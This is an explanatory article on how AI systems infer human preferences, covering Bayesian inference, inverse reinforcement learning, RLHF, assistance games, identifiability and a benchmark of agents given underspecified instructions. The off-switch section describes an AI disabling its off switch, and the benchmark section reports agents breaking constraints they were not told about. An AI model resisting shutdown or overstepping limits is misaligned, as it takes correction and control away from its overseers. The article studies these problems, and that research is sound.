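# Inferring human preferences when intentions are ambiguous, state is hidden and conditions change

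## How does a system infer what a person wants?

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from their choices, instructions, corrections and ratings. Any system that acts on someone's behalf has to solve it in some form, whether it recommends films, writes code or tidies a kitchen. People easily misstate their objectives when they specify them directly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the objective from evidence.

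The idea that choices are evidence of preferences is older than AI. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices "revealed preferences". Several theorems support this practice. The best known, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a single numerical scale, called utility, can represent them, and the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning adopted this approach, usually calling utility "reward".

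The standard method in AI adds probability to it. The system starts with a list of possible preferences, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person does something informative. This is called Bayesian belief tracking, where a "belief" is the current set of probabilities.

### States, rewards and noisy choices

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the usual definitions. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough to settle how good things are and to predict what is likely to follow from each action. In a kitchen it might cover what is in the cupboards, whether the kettle is on and where the robot stands. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function* $R$ gives each state or action a number for how much the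 person values it, and the *return* is the total reward along one whole course of events:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 2 that arrives in ten steps counts for about 0.7 now. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning methods search for such a policy by trial and error.

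Nobody can observe a reward function directly. Hadfield-Menell points out that with unlimited data a system could learn how its environment works, but could not learn the person's goal without some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. The most common assumption is *Boltzmann-rational choice*: a person picks better options more often, but not always, and the probability rises exponentially with value. For a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, under reward function $r$,

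$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. Many researchers instead use the *temperature*, $1/\beta$, where a high temperature means erratic choices. When a choice is one step in a longer course of action, the model uses the expected return from that choice instead of the immediate reward.

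Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula by deriving it for a person who settles for "good enough". If an observer knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other justifications, including an older axiom from psychology that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Convenience is surely another reason for using the formula. It is still in common use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, applies it to a learner whose estimates of what is rewarding settle on the true values only over time.

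### Maya's drink

A small example shows the whole method at work. Maya likes either coffee or tea. Her favourite is worth 2 to her, the other drink is worth 0, and her choice temperature is 1. If coffee is her favourite, the probability that she picks coffee on a given morning is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} \approx 0.88$$

and she picks tea on the remaining 12% of mornings. If tea is her favourite, the two figures change places.

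A system that serves Maya knows all this but not which drink she prefers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each reward function after a choice:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the *prior*, the probability before the choice, and $P(r \mid c)$ is the *posterior*, the probability after it. If the system starts with an even prior and Maya takes coffee, the posterior for coffee is $0.88 \times 0.5$ divided by $(0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5)$, or 88%. That posterior becomes the prior for the next morning. If she takes coffee again, the posterior rises to about 98%.

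The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each choice of coffee multiplies the odds that the person prefers coffee by $e^2$, about 7.4, and each choice of tea divides them by the same factor.

| What Maya has chosen so far | Odds, coffee to tea | Probability that she prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Coffee | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| Coffee, coffee | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| Coffee, tea | 1 to 1 | 50% |
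| Coffee, coffee, tea | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The order of the choices does not affect the probability, and no finite run of coffees brings it to 100%. The assumed temperature affects it a good deal. One coffee would have moved the probability only to 73% at a temperature of 2, but to 98% at a temperature of 0.5.

### Learning from demonstrations, comparisons and shared tasks

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, in control theory. The founding AI paper is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which presents two algorithms for the case where the system knows the person's entire policy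 and one for the more realistic case where it has only some recorded stretches of behaviour. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and they used a rule of thumb to choose one.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidates and gave each a probability, as in Maya's case, but their candidates were whole reward functions over many states. They could not compute the posterior exactly, so they drew samples from it. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also explain that a system should infer rewards rather than copy the person's actions because a reward function still applies when the surroundings change. If someone moves the kettle, the system can still use Maya's taste in drinks as a guide,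 but not her old movements around the kitchen.

People can judge many things that they cannot demonstrate. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on a reward function learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this work at scale by running three processes side by side. The system acts and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network adjusts the reward estimate to fit these choices, assuming that the probability of preferring a clip follows the Boltzmann formula, with the clip's total reward as its value. The model also assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the better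 clip is obvious. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

RLHF is a simplified form of belief tracking that usually fits one reward function instead of keeping a probability for each candidate. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the comparisons and used the disagreement among them as a rough measure of uncertainty, to help choose which clips to show next. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. RLHF still became widespread, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining and fine-tuning followed by RLHF as the dominant way to train general AI assistants.

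Jeon and colleagues treat both demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set of options, and extend the idea to behaviour that people do not intend as feedback. To interpret a behaviour, the system needs to know what else the person could have done, and what each option would have meant for the system's own conduct. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch could have left the robot alone. They chose to have it do nothing further rather than continue with what it was about to do, and the robot can use Bayes' rule to treat that choice as evidence of what the person wants, as it would with any other comparison.

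Both methods treat the person as a source of data outside the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person part of the problem. In an *assistance game*, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function. That function is the person's reward, and it depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn what the person wants as it acts. It does this without adopting the person's tastes. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

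When the person is treated as part of the problem, they can do better by teaching the robot than by demonstrating what an expert would do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values staples slightly more, at 0.51 each against 0.49 for paperclips. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but a robot that knows how to interpret this choice will make 50 of each, worth 50.

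Exact solutions require a lot of computation, because the machine must plan for everything it might learn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that researchers largely regard the general problem as intractable, and they solve exactly a special class in which one well-chosen human action settles what the goal is. Approximate methods can now handle much larger problems. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a version of the game Minecraft in which the person has a house in mind and the number of possible houses exceeds $10^{400}$, whereas earlier work had managed about ten possible goals. A simulated person working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the person needed only 158 such actions, and the pair completed 80%. In a study with human players, the assistant also cut the number of actions,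 and the players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Theory has advanced more slowly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lists finding algorithms that provably learn to play these games optimally as an open problem, and offers a procedure for one subclass, communication games.

### When part of the world is hidden

In the original assistance game both players see the state of the world, and only the preference is hidden. Often the world is hidden too. Under *partial observability* an agent sees signals about the state and not the state itself. The mathematics comes from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it to bear on AI. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state, and after taking action $a$ and receiving signal $o$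 it computes a new one:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The sum updates the old belief to allow for what may have happened since. The factor in front weights each state by how well it accounts for the signal. $\propto$ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot cannot look inside Maya's coffee tin but can see a warning light on the lid. Yesterday it estimated a 90% probability that the tin held coffee. Tins that hold coffee run out by the next day one time in five, so before looking at the light the robot lowers that probability to 72%. The light comes on for 90% of empty tins and 10% of tins that still hold coffee. If the light is on, the probability that the tin is empty is $0.28 \times 0.9$ divided by $(0.28 \times 0.9 + 0.72 \times 0.1)$,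 about 78%.

In this scheme, a preference is a hidden part of the state. If it never changes and Maya's choices count as signals about it, the formula reduces to the one that tracked her taste in drinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this translation to prove that, for a person and a machine to play an assistance game optimally together, the machine needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, not the rest of the history. Planning with that belief is still hard because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps.

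### Why the approach appeals

Belief tracking gives a system probabilities that it can act on. After one coffee, a cup of coffee is worth $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$ to Maya on average, and a cup of tea is worth $0.12 \times 2 = 0.24$. The system serves coffee but keeps the 12% probability that she wants tea, in case she later chooses it.

The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of information. Before Maya has chosen anything, either drink is worth 1 on average, and a reliable answer to "coffee or tea?" would raise that to 2, so the question is worth 1. Its value falls to 0.24 after one coffee and about 0.04 after two, so a system that subtracts even a small amount for bothering her will soon stop asking. Watching one more of her ordinary, error-prone choices is worth 0.76 at the start but nothing after the first coffee, because information has value only if it could change what the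 system does. A second coffee would confirm the plan, and a tea would only bring the odds back to even, where coffee is still as good a bet as tea.

That principle also explains when uncertainty about preferences affects behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system that will receive no more evidence should follow the best policy for the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. It therefore behaves as if it were sure of that average. Uncertainty affects a system's behaviour when a person can still give it information, for example by stopping it.

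Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work this out for a robot that is considering some action of unknown value $U$ to a person. The robot can go ahead, it can switch itself off for a value of 0, or it can announce its plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. A person who knows $U$ and chooses rationally will allow the action exactly when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of $U$ with all the negative cases replaced by 0, which can never be less than the value of going ahead or of switching off:

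$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −4. Going ahead is worth 0.5 on average, while waiting is worth 0.9 because the person will block the action if it is bad. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even though it is fairly confident in its plan and nobody programmed obedience as a separate rule. Many in the field consider this the strongest attraction of the approach, since a machine that takes its objective as given has a reason to disable the switch whenever the person might press it by mistake.

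Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the result requires the robot to be uncertain about what the person wants and the person to be reasonably good at choosing. In the example, if the person chooses wrongly more than about 31% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, the robot does better to act without waiting. They illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

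### What the method takes for granted

The calculation of Maya's taste went through smoothly because the example supplied everything that it needed. Four assumptions did the work.

A system can infer a person's true preference only if it is among the candidates the system considers. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability a preference already has, so a preference that starts at zero stays there whatever Maya does. The system considered only a coffee lover and a tea lover, so it could not infer that she likes cocoa, or that she likes coffee before noon and tea after it.

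The model of human choice has to be right, because the jump from 50% to 88% comes entirely from the figures of 0.88 and 0.12, which come from the Boltzmann formula with a temperature of 1. The model also includes the set of options the person could choose from. Jeon and colleagues call unstated option sets risky because when a person gives a demonstration, nobody lists what else the person might have done, so the system has to guess.

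When Maya chooses coffee, the system infers that she prefers it to tea. This inference assumes that both drinks were available and that she and the system both knew this. The original form of assistance games includes this assumption, since both players observe the state and each other's actions. Versions with partial observability relax it, so they need a correct model of what each player can observe.

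Finally, the preference has to stay constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static, and Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's policy does not change over time. These assumptions let the system multiply together the evidence from separate mornings without regard to their dates, so a coffee Maya chose last year shifts the odds as much as one she chose today.

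## Why can the same behaviour fit many different preferences?

The system in Maya's kitchen could learn her taste because it considered only two reward functions, and they predicted different behaviour. But many possible reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, and no amount of observation can distinguish between them. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function. Often it would not, even if the system sees everything the person sees and the person's tastes never change.

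The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. If nothing matters to a person, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their rule of thumb is to pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the function it picks may still not be the true one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another trivial fit, which assigns any positive reward to whatever the person did in each state and zero to everything else.

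Occasional mistakes narrow the range of preferences that fit a person's behaviour. If Maya always picks coffee, a system learns only that coffee is at least as good as tea. If she picks it on 88% of mornings and her temperature is 1, coffee must be worth 2 more than tea, because no other difference gives that percentage. This rules out a reward of zero for both drinks, which would give 50%. The drinks could still be worth 2 and 0 or 102 and 100, but no choice between them depends on that. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial.

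### Moving reward from one step to another

Most choices lead to further choices, and then how often someone picks each option no longer determines the rewards. Suppose Maya can drink instant coffee now, or grind beans now and drink fresh coffee one step later. Her discount is 0.9, her temperature is 1, and she grinds beans on 69% of mornings. By the Boltzmann formula, grinding and then drinking is worth 0.8 more to her than the instant coffee. But her choices do not show how much of the value comes from grinding and how much from drinking.

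| | If Maya enjoys grinding | If Maya hates grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for instant coffee | 3 | 3 |
| Reward for grinding beans | 2 | −7 |
| Reward for drinking fresh coffee | 2 | 12 |
| Return from grinding, then drinking | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 | −7 + 0.9 × 12 = 3.8 |
| Mornings on which she grinds | 69% | 69% |

*Potential shaping* is the general recipe for building such pairs. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

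$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the table, the state in which the beans are ground has a potential of −10 and the other states have 0. Grinding therefore loses 9, and drinking gains 10, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Over any longer course of events the additions also cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of plans does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the technique in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) to give a learning agent extra rewards as hints without changing what it should finally do. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave that unchanged without further knowledge of the environment.

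Cao and colleagues worked out how much a person's behaviour leaves open when they choose by a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. Let $v(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that follows, and let $\lambda$ be the temperature. For any choice of $v$ at all, exactly one reward function gives those values and the observed policy $\pi$:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

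Counting unknowns also shows why many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function has $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $k-1$ independent probabilities per state, because each state's probabilities must add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to a 2002 economics paper by Magnac and Thesmar on models of people's choices over time.

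### When the ambiguity does harm

This ambiguity doesn't matter while Maya's options stay the same, because both columns of the table rank her plans identically. A system could use either to predict her mornings or recommend a drink. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that under the Boltzmann model, reward functions that produce the same behaviour in an environment also rank all policies there in the same order. The guarantee is weaker if the person never makes mistakes. The reward functions that fit their behaviour then agree on the best policies but can rank the others differently, which matters as soon as the best policy is unavailable.

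The ambiguity does harm when a robot has an option that Maya never had. It could grind the beans overnight, so that she only has to drink the coffee when she wakes. If she enjoys grinding, this replaces a morning worth 3.8 to her with one worth 2. If she hates grinding, the new morning is worth 12. The robot can't tell from her past behaviour whether it would be helping.

A change in how the world works can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land on the square to its right, the square above that one, or the square below it. Other moves slip in the same way. One reward function could give 1 for landing on any of those three squares. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either of the other two. Both average 1 for an attempt to move right, and if moves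 to the left have the opposite rewards, the two functions produce identical behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery and every move succeeds, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks the worst-case *regret*, meaning how much worse a policy does than the best one available for the true preferences. If the discount or the effects of actions change even slightly, two reward functions that fitted the same behaviour before the change can be at distance 1 after it. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee of transfer, but it does not show that typical reward functions fail to transfer. The grid example also depends on rewards for where the agent lands, so it does not arise if reward can depend only on the state and the action.

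### Watching in more than one environment

Changed conditions expose the ambiguity, so they can also help to remove it. Suppose Maya's grinder starts to spoil half of its batches, leaving her with no coffee on those mornings, but she likes or dislikes grinding as much as before. If she enjoys grinding, the attempt is now worth 2.9, and she makes it on 48% of mornings. If she hates it, the attempt is worth −1.6, and she makes it on 1%. A few weeks of observing her with the faulty grinder would therefore show whether she enjoys or hates grinding, which could not be learned from years of observing her with the good one.

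Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two people share a reward function but differ in their discount rates, or act in sufficiently different environments, their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" requires. Two environments cannot identify the true reward function if shaping it with one potential in the first and another potential in the second can produce the same function, and that function differs from the original by more than a constant. The shaped function would then fit the behaviour in both environments as well as the true one does. The constant always remains undetermined, but it affects no decision. Full identification may not be necessary, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement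 Learning* (2026) describes a proof that enough variety among environments guarantees transfer without it.

The theorem applies only if the two people have the same tastes, or one person keeps the same tastes in both settings, and if they make mistakes in the way the model assumes. Cao and colleagues add that when the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in estimating behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Watching someone in two similar kitchens would therefore help little in practice.

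A learner will do better if it can choose the environments in which people give demonstrations. Amin and Singh showed that a learner free to pick any environment needs only a few, with the number growing as the logarithm of the number of states. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) covers the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments, such as those a robotics lab can create by varying the weight or friction of objects. The method first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then keeps requesting demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however long the list is. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations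 than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

These guarantees suit a laboratory better than a home, where an assistant can rarely change someone's environment to see what they do. Villin and colleagues assume that such changes are easy compared with collecting demonstrations, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the demonstrator's temperature is known.

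### Preferences or irrationality?

More environments help only if the system knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the case where the system has to infer that too.

They assume that behaviour has two hidden causes, the reward function $R$ and what they call a *planner*, $p$. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, skill and bias, and turns a reward function into a policy. An observer can learn at most the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

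Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. If Maya drinks coffee, she may like coffee and choose what she likes, hate coffee and reliably choose what she hates, or have no preferences and follow a fixed rule of choosing coffee. An anti-rational person with reward $-R$ does exactly what a rational person with reward $R$ does, in every environment. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged. Seeing what Maya does when the grinder is faulty therefore cannot distinguish $R$ from $-R$, although it could separate the two columns of the table.

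Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be run to produce the policy, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn a description of the policy into a complete explanation, in which the reward is zero and the planner ignores it and always follows that policy. That explanation is close to the shortest possible. The anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs.

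Finally, the true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such differences. It would also depend on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with arguments but offer it only as a conjecture. If it is true, a system that favours simpler explanations will favour a wrong one over the true one. Simplicity cannot rule out the reversed preference in either case.

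One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. The objection does little to show that simplicity can identify the true explanation, because designing the special language would require already knowing that explanation.

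The better reply is that we can start with assumptions about how people choose. Suppose a system gives a 90% probability to Maya choosing mostly what she likes and 10% to her choosing mostly what she dislikes, with even odds on her taste. As she goes on choosing mostly coffee, the probability that she prefers coffee rises towards 90% but no higher. That limit comes entirely from the assumption about Maya, and few people would object to an assumption that raises it to nearly 100%. Armstrong and Mindermann also favour making such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people must share some of them, because people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree.

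Assuming that people are mostly sensible removes absurd explanations but leaves many ordinary ones. If Maya drinks a third coffee at four o'clock and sleeps badly, she may value the coffee more than the sleep, or she may underestimate what it does to her. Both explanations fit a mostly sensible person, but they call for different help. Researchers have tried to learn such biases from data instead of assuming them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites several studies in which modelling a person's errors or uncertainty improved the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps.

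### How accurate must the model of choice be?

Any usable model of human choice will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between how people choose and how the system assumes they choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches leave the inferred reward good enough, given unlimited data. They extended the results in their 2024 paper. For a system that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, the results are these:

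| What the system gets wrong | What is still guaranteed in the same environment |
|---|---|
| The temperature | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The exact probabilities, if the best action in each state is still the likeliest and every action has some chance | The correct best policies |
| The discount, even slightly | Neither |
| The effects of actions, even slightly | Neither |

A wrong temperature does little harm because it only rescales the inferred preferences. If a system assumes a temperature of 2 when Maya's is 1, it will conclude that coffee is worth 4 more than tea to her, rather than 2, but it will still serve her coffee. A system that assumes people choose perfectly lacks this tolerance, since Skalse and Abate found no form of misspecification under which its guarantee still holds.

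Any error in the discount, however small, can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one, at half the maximum distance from it. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount to give a nearly correct reward, but their later paper shows that this isn't guaranteed.

In the coffee example, suppose Maya enjoys grinding, as in the first column, but the system assumes her discount is 0.89 when it is 0.9. A reward of 91.02 for grinding and −98 for drinking fresh coffee then explains her behaviour perfectly, because it makes the fresh coffee worth $91.02 - 0.89 \times 98 = 3.8$. At her true discount, the same rewards make the fresh coffee worth only 2.82, less than the instant, so the system would recommend the wrong drink.

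That mistake required implausibly large rewards. If the system considered only rewards between −20 and 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount could shift the value of fresh coffee by at most 0.2, too little to reverse a preference of 0.8. Sensible limits on the candidate rewards can therefore help a lot, provided that the true reward lies within them. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about restricting the set of reward functions. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them.

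Even with limits on the size of rewards, a small error in measuring behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If coffee is worth 0.01 more to Maya than tea, she picks it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point is enough. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions close to zero does not prevent this, because shaping can make the individual rewards large while the preference between policies stays slight. How much such a reversal matters depends on how its effect is measured. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall scale of the preference, so reversing a slight preference counts as a complete failure. Villin and colleagues instead measure the reward lost, and find that a slightly mistaken demonstrator adds an error proportional to the size of the mistakes.

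Nearly all of this theory assumes that people discount the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step, which is probably false. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically instead, steeply over the near future and gently after that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) begins to extend the theory to such people. Similarly, people act on their own beliefs about the world, including the effects of their actions, so a system has to infer those beliefs too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far observed behaviour leaves those beliefs undetermined, and which actions could follow from them under new conditions.

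### Confident and wrong

Keeping a probability for every candidate explanation protects a system against these problems when the true explanation is on the list. Candidates that predict the same behaviour keep their relative probabilities however much data arrives, so the system rightly stays uncertain between them.

If the true explanation is not among the candidates, the posterior can become confident and wrong, because Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability goes to the candidate that predicts the data best, even if its predictions are very poor.

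Suppose Maya would enjoy tea more, but she is half asleep in the morning and habit leads her to coffee 60% of the time. The system has only its two original candidates, a coffee lover and a tea lover, each of whom picks their favourite on 88% of mornings. After 100 mornings, Maya has chosen coffee 60 times and tea 40 times. Each of the 20 extra coffees multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by $e^2$, so the odds reach $e^{40}$ to 1, or more than $10^{17}$ to 1, and more data would raise them further. The system is now almost certain that she prefers coffee, so it serves the wrong drink. It has also stopped asking her, because at those odds the expected benefit of asking is almost zero.

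*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) argues that when a method fits a single reward function using a wrong model of behaviour, the fitted reward is still mathematically well defined but may not be the one the person has.

Comparing Maya's choices with the model's predictions would catch the mistake about her. A coffee lover should choose coffee about 88 times in 100, give or take 3, so a count of 60 shows that something is wrong with the model, whatever the odds are. This check works only because the wrong model fits badly. If habit led Maya to choose coffee on 88% of mornings, the coffee-lover model would fit her choices perfectly, and only evidence from outside those mornings could reveal that she would rather have tea.

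## What do AI agents do when a request is ambiguous?

Even if Maya tells the system what she wants, instead of leaving it to infer her tastes from her behavior over years of mornings, her instructions can leave gaps. Suppose she asks an assistant to "get more of the good coffee". "The good coffee" is ambiguous because it could mean either of two coffees in her cupboard, and she hasn't said how much she is willing to spend. This is an *underspecified request*, an instruction that leaves out something needed to do what the person intends, or leaves it open to several readings.

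A system that tracks beliefs about what the user wants treats her request as one more piece of evidence, and the request fits several intentions. Her silence about the price is also ambiguous, because she may not care about it or may think her limit is too obvious to mention.

Much of the evidence on how current systems handle such gaps comes from tests of *agents*, which are language models that act through tools, for example by running code, sending messages or placing orders. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, sort the gaps by what the instruction fails to settle. The *goal* is the result the person wants. The *context* is the information needed to produce it, such as which file to use. *Constraints* are limits on what the agent may do along the way. Each can be ambiguous or missing, as three of their tasks show:

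| Gap | Complete instruction | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file | Produce a suitable summary of the file | Names the file but not what to produce |
| Context | Write a sales report from the authoritative source | Refers only to "available sources" | Gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
| Constraint | Prepare a schedule without opening protected material | Forbids clearly secret material, but describes tools that open profiles as resources for the job | Does not mention the ban |

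### Finishing the job and keeping to the rules

AM-Bench, from October 2026, has 48 tasks of this practical kind, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. With a language model's help, Huang and colleagues wrote one complete and six underspecified versions of each task, and gave them all to 20 agents. Each agent combined one of five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) with one of four *harnesses*, the programs that feed a model its context and run the tools it calls. Each agent attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each, and got no reply if it asked a question.

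Two separate checks graded each run. Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it kept to every limit in the complete instruction, including any limit that its own version left out. A run succeeds only if it passes both. Subtracting the success rate from the completion rate gives the share of runs that finished the job but broke a rule:

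| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Completed but broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 0.9% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 1.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
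| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Averaged across the ambiguous and missing versions, gaps in the goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, but most runs remained compliant. This figure somewhat overstates the harm because agents that stopped to ask were counted as not finishing, even though asking may have been the right choice. Gaps in the context lowered the completion rate almost as much. They also made agents read and write about 60% more text than complete instructions did, probably because the agents searched for and compared possible sources.

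A gap in the constraints had nearly the opposite effect. It cut completion by only 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0.

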